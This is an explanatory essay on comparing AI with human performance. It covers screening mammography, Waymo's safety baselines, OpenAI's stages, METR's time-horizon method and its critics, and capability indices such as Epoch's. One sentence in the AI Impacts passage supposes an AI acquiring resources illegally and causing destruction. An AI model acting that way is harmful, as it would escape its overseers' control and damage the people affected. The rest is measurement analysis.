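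| Who reads | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 63.7% | 97.8% |
| AI alone | 58.6% | 97.8% |
| Full procedure, radiologists only | 73.9% | 97.9% |
| Full procedure with AI as first reader | 74.6% | 97.9% |

On its own, the program was worse than one ordinary radiologist. With the program in the first reader's place, the procedure was about as good as before, since the difference between 73.9% and 74.6% could easily be chance. This was partly because the program caught different cancers. It flagged 19% of the interval cancers, and the first reader flagged 7%. A claim about the level of the program alone would have made it look useless, although it could have taken over nearly half of the reading.

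The study's researchers had to simulate some of the third reader's decisions. Nobody could examine the women whom only the AI would have called back, so some of the AI's apparent false alarms may have been cancers.

The existing arrangement also differs from country to country. Most American clinics use one reader, so a program could improve on American screening and still fall short of Danish screening. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined the Swedish trial with two others, including one from Korea, where national screening uses one reader. It advised against using the combined figure because the trials addressed different questions.

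### Three drivers

Companies and governments compare self-driving cars with at least three different drivers. The first is the average driver. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash rates beside those of all human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The rates for any injury, per million miles, vary a lot by city:

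| Area | Waymo | Average driver | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but their advantage over the average driver is much bigger in San Francisco. Human drivers' injury crash rate there is more than three times their rate in Phoenix.

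Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but it uses public crash reports and lets anyone download the data. The most debatable step is an adjustment for the 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without it, the average driver's overall rate would fall to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%.

The average driver is close to the existing arrangement, since the average covers everyone now on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. But many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or an Uber, and professional drivers may be safer or more dangerous than average. Waymo says no public data would allow that comparison.

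The second driver is a computer model of someone who never looks away from the road. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes it as a driver that "simply does not exist in the human population". According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the model reacts after a short delay and then brakes with steadily increasing force up to a limit. It can also swerve. The delay comes from data on people who had their eyes on the road. Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening the delay, which *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) likens to selecting a different percentile of the human population.

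A fully attentive driver has no crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while fully attentive. Waymo instead uses a model of such a driver to simulate what they would have done in particular crashes. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a child who had stepped out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, causing a minor injury. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says a fully attentive person would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the difference was important, because a car moving at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

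Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, favours a third reference, the careful and competent driver. The crash happened within two blocks of a primary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have responded to those risks in advance. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also reports his observation that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records.

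Koopman's criticism seems right. Waymo's model puts its imaginary driver in the same situation as the car, presumably already travelling at 17 mph, so it doesn't account for drivers who would have approached more slowly. The federal safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, which the 14 mph figure doesn't measure.

Section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. The first is that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is Koopman's phrase. The second is that the roads should be safer with these vehicles than they would otherwise be, which uses the existing arrangement as the reference.

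A vehicle could meet either aim without the other. Suppose careful drivers had one injury crash per million miles, average drivers had four, and a new vehicle had two. Replacing average drivers with this vehicle would prevent 200 injury crashes every 100 million miles, but the vehicle would still fail to meet the first aim. A vehicle as safe as a careful driver could fail to meet the second if it mostly attracted people who would have taken the train.

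The Law Commissions, official bodies that review British law, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident, and the average driver. The people they consulted all wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, later proposed the competent and careful driver as the minimum standard. It argued that this driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought this standard was too low for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard and that demanding one would delay the benefits.

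No crash data exist for this driver either. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, partly because small trials can't produce enough evidence and partly because crash statistics arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. Its draft lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority uses a more concrete definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Parliament is due to receive the final British principles in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association.

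### Organisations, and OpenAI's fifth stage

Many jobs are done by organisations. No one person, however able, can run an airline or make a modern computer chip. Comparing an AI with individuals, even the best ones, therefore leaves out much of what people achieve, as Rodriguez Louro and Rodger argued.

OpenAI has used organisations as a reference. In July 2024 it showed its staff a scale with five stages, which Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes for Fortune:

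1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation
2. "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. AI that can help with invention
5. AI that can do the work of an organisation

OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first stage and close to the second. Goldman pointed out that AGI, the company's stated goal, is not on the list.

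One objection is that the fifth stage already describes superintelligence rather than human-level AI. Nick Bostrom uses that word for minds that greatly outperform the best humans across many general fields. One form he describes is collective superintelligence, which gets its ability from combining many lesser minds. An AI that replaced a whole company would seem to fit that description.

That depends on the company. Plenty of corner shops and taxi firms run well without anyone exceptional, and an AI that ran one would match a few ordinary people. An AI that could do the work of any organisation, including a large research laboratory, would be beyond every individual human, though matching organisations isn't the same as greatly outperforming them. OpenAI's wording, as Goldman reports it, leaves open which organisation is meant, so the objection is correct on only one of the two readings.

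The taxi firm example is also a reason to doubt the order of the stages. If nobody at the firm has a doctorate, an AI could in principle reach stage 5 for that firm without reaching stage 2. The stages look more like five different uses of AI than five successive levels.

### When a group beats its best member

Organisations can outperform their best members mainly because they divide up work and combine judgments. The value of dividing up work is easy to see, since a surgeon and an anaesthetist can do together what neither could do alone. Combining judgments is less reliable. Suppose that three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

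0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. With eleven such people, the figure rises to 92%. But if one of the three is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, and the group would do better to let the most accurate member decide.

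Real groups also make correlated errors. In the Danish study, the first reader found 63.7% of cancers. If a second reader were equally good, made independent errors and could recall a woman without anyone else's agreement, the pair would find 87% (1 − 0.363²). The actual procedure found 73.9%. Both readers probably miss many of the same faint tumours, and the third reader can overrule a colleague who was right. In exchange, the procedure avoids recalling many healthy women.

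In British breast cancer screening, a group of readers did no better than one of its members at detecting invasive cancers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women in the National Health Service (NHS). The study counted cancers found up to 39 months later, so every reader's sensitivity looks low. For invasive cancers, sensitivity was 43% for the first reader, 46% for the second, 46% for the final decision and 54% for the AI. In four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which made their errors less independent.

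The final decision was still better than the first reader's in other ways. First readers wanted to call back 5.5% of women, while the services called back 4.0% and found slightly more cancers. An organisation can therefore be better than its members at avoiding false alarms but no better at finding disease, so a claim that an AI is "better than the organisation" needs to state the measure, just as a claim that it is "better than a person" does.

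### Low standards, moving standards and shared errors

The most common worry about using the existing service as the reference is that a bad service sets a low standard. Suppose a poor district has no doctor, and its health ministry installs a chatbot that is clearly better than nothing. If the ministry then cancels its plan to hire a doctor, patients may end up worse off than if it had refused the chatbot. The ministry's mistake was to leave that plan out of the comparison. Demsetz's test would have included it, but a ministry that wants to save money has an incentive to leave it out. A fixed minimum is a useful safeguard. British law has one for driving, since its "careful and competent" standard would stay the same even if average driving got worse.

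An average improvement can also hide worse results for some groups. A self-driving fleet could prevent many crashes between cars and still be more dangerous for cyclists. The British draft principles address this by requiring developers to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Waymo's figures are reassuring here, with 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists and 93% fewer that injure pedestrians.

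The reference also changes as institutions adopt AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's programme found 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screenings before it added AI and 8.2 afterwards. A new procedure that found 7.5 would have done better than the old service but worse than the present one. This is an advantage for a hospital choosing what to buy, which should compare each product with what it has now. But it is a serious flaw when tracking AI progress over the years, since an AI that had stopped improving would seem to get worse. Claims that compare AI with an existing service therefore need to state the date of that service as well as its location.

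Accountability is harder to include. A radiologist who misses a tumour or a driver who runs someone over can explain the decision, lose their licence or face a court. Crash rates and sensitivities don't measure this. Kelly and colleagues encountered a small version of the problem because NHS software required a reason for every recall and the AI didn't provide one.

Accountability is still part of an arrangement, so lawmakers can build it into the new one. Section 6 of the British Act requires every authorised vehicle to have a designated entity with general responsibility for its safety. The entity must be of good repute and have enough money. Section 8 lets the government suspend an authorisation if a vehicle breaks a traffic law. These sections were not yet in force in June 2026. If they work as planned, a victim might find it easier to hold a company to account than an uninsured driver.

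Copies of one system also share their errors. Austin's school district counted at least 19 incidents in which Waymo cars passed its school buses, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the cars had passed buses, or failed to stop fully for them, while children were getting on or off, and that Waymo recalled its software in December. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in crash statistics, so a fleet can have an excellent crash record while repeatedly making a dangerous error.

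An average rate can't reveal this kind of risk. EVMagz reports that the regulator's evaluation after the Santa Monica crash covered about 3,067 vehicles with the same driving system. If 3,067 human drivers each had a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous lapse on any given day, about three would lapse each day, and more than 15 would almost never lapse on the same day. If a software fault instead affected every car in a fleet of the same size on one day in 1,000, the average would still be about three lapses a day, but all 3,067 would happen on the same day.

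Kelly and colleagues saw a mild case when they ran the Google system at two London screening services. The radiologists never acted on its results, so no patient was affected. The researchers had set the system's threshold using mammograms from 2016. On new images from 2023, it would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. The researchers changed the threshold after about two weeks, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Correcting a shared error can be quick, since one update reaches every copy, whereas a hospital has to retrain its radiologists one at a time. But somebody has to notice the error first, and the researchers noticed this one because human readers were still doing the job alongside the AI.

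## Time, tools, cost and reliability in the comparison

Whether an AI outperforms people can depend on the budget. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared what AI agents and people achieve for the same money in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best agent came out ahead with $1,000 to spend, but people would have achieved more than twice as much with $10,000.

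### The price of a 1% gain

Since May 2024 the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for every 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work.

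METR then let six AI models work on the problem alone, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and running costs. The models started from a record set in March 2026. Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. With $10,000, people would have made the training about 4% faster.

The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which AI and people achieve equal gains. AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. People would gain about 1.3% for $3,300, so an agent with that horizon would also have gained about 1.3% at that cost. The best agent finished at only about 1.5%, which suggests that it found most of its improvements in the first third of its budget.

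The crossing point depends heavily on the assumed wage, which is a guess because the contestants are volunteers. At $300 an hour, a 1% gain would cost people about $5,000, and the best agent's horizon would rise to roughly $7,000 with no change in the abilities of the agent or the people. The true horizons may also be higher because another 1% may now cost people more than $2,500. People had been improving the program for almost two years before the agents started and had presumably already found the easiest gains. METR did not test any of the models released since, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

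Companies rarely have to choose between people alone and AI alone. Someone who knew when to use an AI agent could in theory do better than either, by letting it make the gains it can achieve at low cost and then taking over. METR is cautious about this because some of its earlier work found that people with AI did worse than people without it.

### Human-level at any cost, or at human cost

AI Impacts (2014) distinguished two senses of "human-level". The term can mean that an AI reproduces what a person does at any cost and speed, or that it does so as cheaply as a person and in the same situations. An AI that needs $10 billion a year to do one person's job is human-level only in the first sense.

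AI Impacts recommends the "at human cost" meaning of human-level AI for questions about jobs, economic growth and AI companies using AI to speed up their own research. It recommends the "at any cost" meaning for predicting how people will react to human-level AI, or whether such an AI might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction. This seems sound, because an AI that could do enormous damage once would be dangerous even if it cost far more than a human worker's salary.

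GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which meets the human baseline if cost is ignored, but its price per game was more than 16 times a human tester's. AI Impacts warned that nobody can say in general how long it takes for AI costs to fall to human levels, because the initial gap varies so much between applications.

Surveys of AI researchers have used a strict version of the human-cost meaning, asking when unaided machines will accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A researcher who expects AI to match people in 2030 but to remain expensive until 2035 should answer 2035, and a newspaper could easily report this as the date when AI will match people. A low price could also let AI replace workers without matching their skill. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply, without reaching parity with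 any competent hairdresser.

### Unequal conditions in language tests

Readers can see a published price, but it's much harder to notice that the people in a comparison answered different questions from the AI or had less to work with. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human scores behind claims that AI had become superhuman at understanding language. One of its main cases was SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tests. The leading systems beat the human baseline on six of them.

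| Test | Questions people answered | How researchers combined the answers | Human score | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100, about 3% of the test | Majority vote of five people | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote of five people | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC | All 166 | Majority vote of four people | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| WiC | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |

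The systems answered every question in each test. The human score for BoolQ is based on only 100 questions, which gives it a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so the AI's lead of 3.4 points could easily be chance. The human scores in the table also represent a small committee on the first three tests but an individual on WiC.

WiC is a test of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The people who took it were not dictionary writers, and the researchers gave them no list of the word's possible meanings so that they would face the same difficulty as a system without one. People still scored higher than the AI, and a dictionary would presumably have widened their lead.

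Low pay may have lowered human scores on other tests. Workers on ReCoRD, a reading test, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and nobody reported what the MultiRC workers earned. Some of the answer keys also contained errors. One BoolQ passage calls shower gel a "perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. This error lowers a careful reader's score and might raise the score of a system that has learned accidental patterns in the training questions.

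This shows that the scores were too weak to support "superhuman", though not that people were better than the systems. The case for "superhuman" was especially weak because ChatGPT, a more general system, scored well below the human baseline on several of the same tests at the time.

Which tools it is fair to allow depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer should let both sides use whatever they would have at work, while a psychologist studying unaided reasoning might take the tools away from both. Comparing a person without a notepad with an AI that can write and run programs, as Astra did for its maze solver, serves neither purpose.

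### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage on a test doesn't show how difficult a job an AI can do, and scores from different tests are hard to put on one scale. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI capability by how long tasks take people. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

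1. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
2. Each AI model attempts every task six times, with software that lets it use tools.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
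4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve in step 3 can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In spring 2026, METR's chart put the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours for 50% success and 4 hours for 80%. These figures fit the formula with b = 1, since 1 / (1 + 4/16) = 0.8.

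METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A 1,000-hour task, in METR's sense, is a single coherent piece of work, such as repairing a complicated system in which every fix exposes another fault. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count, because a thousand people could each do one.

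METR's time-horizon tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second. The longest include the research problems in RE-Bench, on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even so, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

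METR added harder tasks in its update of 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

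### Whose hours they are

The professionals whom METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are far more skilled than a typical person, but they have usually never seen the project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the code could be much faster.

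METR found that the engineers who maintained its software were 5 to 18 times faster than outside testers on problems from that code. Witkin uses this result in *Against the METR graph* to argue that the human times are badly inflated. If the same ratio held for every task, a horizon of 27 hours in outside testers' time would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours in maintainers' time.

The AI also starts without knowing the project, so "inflated" isn't quite the right word. Outside testers are a fair comparison for a company choosing between an AI and a freelancer for a job, but a poor one for a company whose own engineer could finish it in a morning. An AI might therefore be the better choice for one company and the worse choice for another, even if their code is identical. Witkin is right, though, that "the time it takes humans" is a misleading description of what METR measures.

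Witkin also objects to the number and choice of testers. Most of the original tasks came from a collection called HCAST, for which METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its staff's professional contacts. The original study used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. So few attempts, by people recruited mainly in this way, can't reliably represent how software engineers perform, or people in general.

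Larger samples would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a forum post, considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Timing two people on every task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. As AI improves, testers need longer tasks, so measuring human performance becomes more expensive and harder to do well.

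Witkin's complaint that METR's hourly pay rewarded testers for working slowly is weaker. The fastest successful tester on each task also earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. At $80 an hour and an average of four hours, the bonus would be $320. With three testers, an ordinary one would have about a one-in-three chance of winning it, worth about $107. Wasting an hour would earn $80 but could lose that chance, so only testers with no hope of finishing first had a clear reason to work slowly.

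### Why the trend is sturdier than the levels

METR's original method treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known, even if it comes from one or two people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results with the uncertainty in those times included.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Including uncertainty in the human times | Margins of error on horizons widen by 14% |
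| A consistent error as large as the spread between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

A factor of 2.3 is large enough to turn 27 hours into anything from about 12 to 62. Accounting for failed attempts also moves the results in the opposite direction from Witkin's criticism. If three people try a task and only one finishes, in five hours, METR's original method records five hours. The other two would have needed longer, if they could have finished at all. Counting them raises the task's estimated length, which gives an AI that solves it a longer horizon. ARC-AGI-3's human baseline similarly leaves out people who got stuck.

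The doubling time hardly changes because it depends on the ratio between horizons. Suppose one model has a horizon of two hours and a later one has eight. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, the true horizons are about 0.9 and 3.5 hours, but the later model is still two doublings ahead. An error of this size shifts the date when models reach a given target by only about 4.3 months at the latest pace, according to the date-shift formula.

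Random error makes individual models even harder to place. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. At the latest pace, AI takes about 13 months to improve from a 5-hour horizon to a 66-hour one. At this length, it is therefore meaningless to say that one model has overtaken another by an hour or two, though a trend across many models can still be informative.

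Witkin had already answered the argument that the trend survives. The error cancels out only if it is the same for every task, and specialists might save little time on short tasks and a great deal on long ones. Suppose the recorded horizon doubles four times, from 1 hour to 16 hours. If a specialist would also need 1 hour for the short task but only 4 hours for the long one, the horizon in specialists' time has doubled only twice. The true doubling time would then be 7.2 months instead of 3.6.

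This is a good argument, and widening the margins of error doesn't answer it. ErnestScribbler describes one such bias that would have the opposite effect, but the available data can't test it, and nobody knows which bias is larger. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than an average tester's would be, and AI is improving faster than the chart shows.

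Witkin suspects that AI models have also seen some of the answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in the original study, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Memorised answers could raise a model's score more at some task lengths than at others, which could distort the trend.

The best evidence for the trend comes from outside this set of tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. One reader made this point in reply to Witkin and asked critics to predict exactly where the trend would fail. If a few unusual testers had created the pattern by accident, it would probably not appear again elsewhere.

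Doubling the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks took people with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because people spend so much of a short task getting started. METR watched recordings of its testers and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25–75% of the time on many 5- to 15-minute tasks.

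Fithian's result partly supports an older objection. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus called it a flawed premise to rate an AI by how long its tasks take people. Experts took nearly 24 hours on average to complete one of METR's tasks, writing code to match payments across time zones and currencies, but a task that takes people a long time isn't necessarily hard for a machine. Fithian found, though, that human time corresponds fairly closely to difficulty for AI at most task lengths outside the flat stretch, so it is a usable but uneven measure on these software tasks.

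### How often the AI has to succeed

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus considers a 50% success rate a low bar, because a worker who failed half of all assignments would soon be unemployed, and he complains that there are no figures for 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower reliability, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

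The level would be much lower, however. If the curve for Claude Mythos Preview held at higher success rates, its 16-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to 51 minutes at 95% and under 10 minutes at 99%. The 95% and 99% figures are extrapolated from two points, and the latter is especially doubtful, but they show that the same model could be said to do a day or two of skilled work or only ten minutes of it, depending on the R chosen.

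At its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who learned which kinds of task GPT-5 reliably completed could safely hand those over, but could not identify them by length alone.

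Even a 50% success rate can be useful when mistakes are easy to find. Suppose that a task takes a person T hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person redoes every failure, the expected human time is

c + (1 − p)T

If a person checks the AI's work and does the whole task themselves when it fails, using the AI saves time on average when the check takes less time than the AI's success rate multiplied by the time the person needs for the task. With an eight-hour task, a 50% success rate and a one-hour check, the person spends five hours on average instead of eight. If the check takes five hours, the average rises to nine hours, which is longer than doing the task without the AI. The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. A missed error in a payment system could cost far more than the saved hours are worth.

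METR's tasks are unusually favourable in this respect because a computer can score them. Its testers also rarely had to deal with other people, limited resources or a situation that changed while they worked. In the original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Those models are long out of date, but models still do worse on messy work than on tidy work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real internal work at about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI.

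METR's November update included work that calls for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that AI companies can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but can't easily do this for choosing a research direction.

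Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently a design can narrowly pass even if METR's staff wouldn't use it. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Without an answer key, a skilled person has to read each design closely to judge it, and that person's time is part of the cost of the AI's work.

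## Single scores of AI ability

METR's time horizon reduces results on more than 200 tasks to one length of time, but those tasks come mostly from software work. A single score of general ability is supposed to cover far more. Some scores are verbal ratings, such as "PhD-level", which someone gives after trying a model or reading its test results. Others are numbers calculated from the results of many tests.

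### Ratings in words

Most verbal ratings compare a model with a type of person. Commentators called GPT-4 a "smart high-schooler" and later models "PhD-level". When GPT-6 Astra came out, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI saw it as the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had wanted. The newsletter itself put Astra in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

Comparing a model to a type of person implies that it has the full range of that person's abilities, but it may lack some of them. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam, unlike a smart high-schooler, but it couldn't remember last week's lesson as the student would. Claims that a model is "PhD-level" usually rest on written questions, although most of a doctorate is several years' work on one problem. Describing progress as a sequence from high school to doctorate also suggests that models acquire easy skills before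 hard ones, as people do.

Ethan Mollick's rating in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* is more careful. He counts an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts on most of the intellectual work that people can do with a computer. This definition includes the population, the statistic and the tasks, which few people specify. He rates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" there, and calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. But he based the rating on his own trials, such as asking the model to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. Another reviewer using different trials might say "not yet", and readers couldn't tell how far apart the two verdicts were.

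### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computes a widely quoted general score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it says combines results from 41 benchmarks. A benchmark tends to become too easy for the best models within one to three years, so a single test can't compare models released far apart.

Models don't all take the same tests, so Epoch has to link the tests. Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, while model Y takes only the hard test and scores 60%. Y is probably stronger and would probably have scored above 90% on the easy test. Item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers, applies this reasoning to all the results at once.

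Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of the same type. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit the results best.

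Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) appear in the formula only as a difference. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every slope, therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. The test results can't determine a zero or a unit, so Epoch has to choose them. It scaled the mathematics index to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so that the numbers would be comparable with the ECI. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and zero has no special meaning.

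This scale has no human reference point. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. This means only that Fable 5.2 scored 24 points above GPT-5. The score isn't comparable to an IQ of 174, which about one person in 2.5 million would reach. Nor does it mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5, because ratios of scores are meaningless on a scale without a true zero.

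If the formula holds, equal steps on the index multiply the odds of success on a given question by the same factor, but the percentage of correct answers doesn't rise evenly. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini on a medium setting has an ECI of 142.0 and scored 19%. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 2.7 for 3.15 points. If each further step of that size multiplied the odds by the same factor, the scores would run 8%, 19%, 39%, 63%, 82% and 93%, with the largest jump in the middle.

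Two models are too few to establish the real curve, and the curves for other benchmarks are steeper or flatter. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts it into an expected score. Equal steps in ECI also need not be equally useful. A business may benefit less from a rise from 39% to 63% on a set of mathematics problems than from a rise from 93% to 99% on its invoices.

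The scores also change after publication. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gave Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By 23 October their scores were 169 and 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). New test results change the fit, which is probably why both scores rose. Anthropic also computes its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks. According to notes by hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, its values aren't directly comparable with the public ones. An ECI value therefore needs a date and the name of whoever computed it.

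Lee's main finding was that Astra ranked above Fable 5.1 overall but below it in software engineering. Epoch computes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. Astra led by two points overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering against Fable's 167. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for writing code would have picked the weaker one.

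### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares models with a well-educated adult, a human reference that the ECI lacks. It scores them on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on unfamiliar problems, memory, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, which a model earns by passing tests of narrower skills. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

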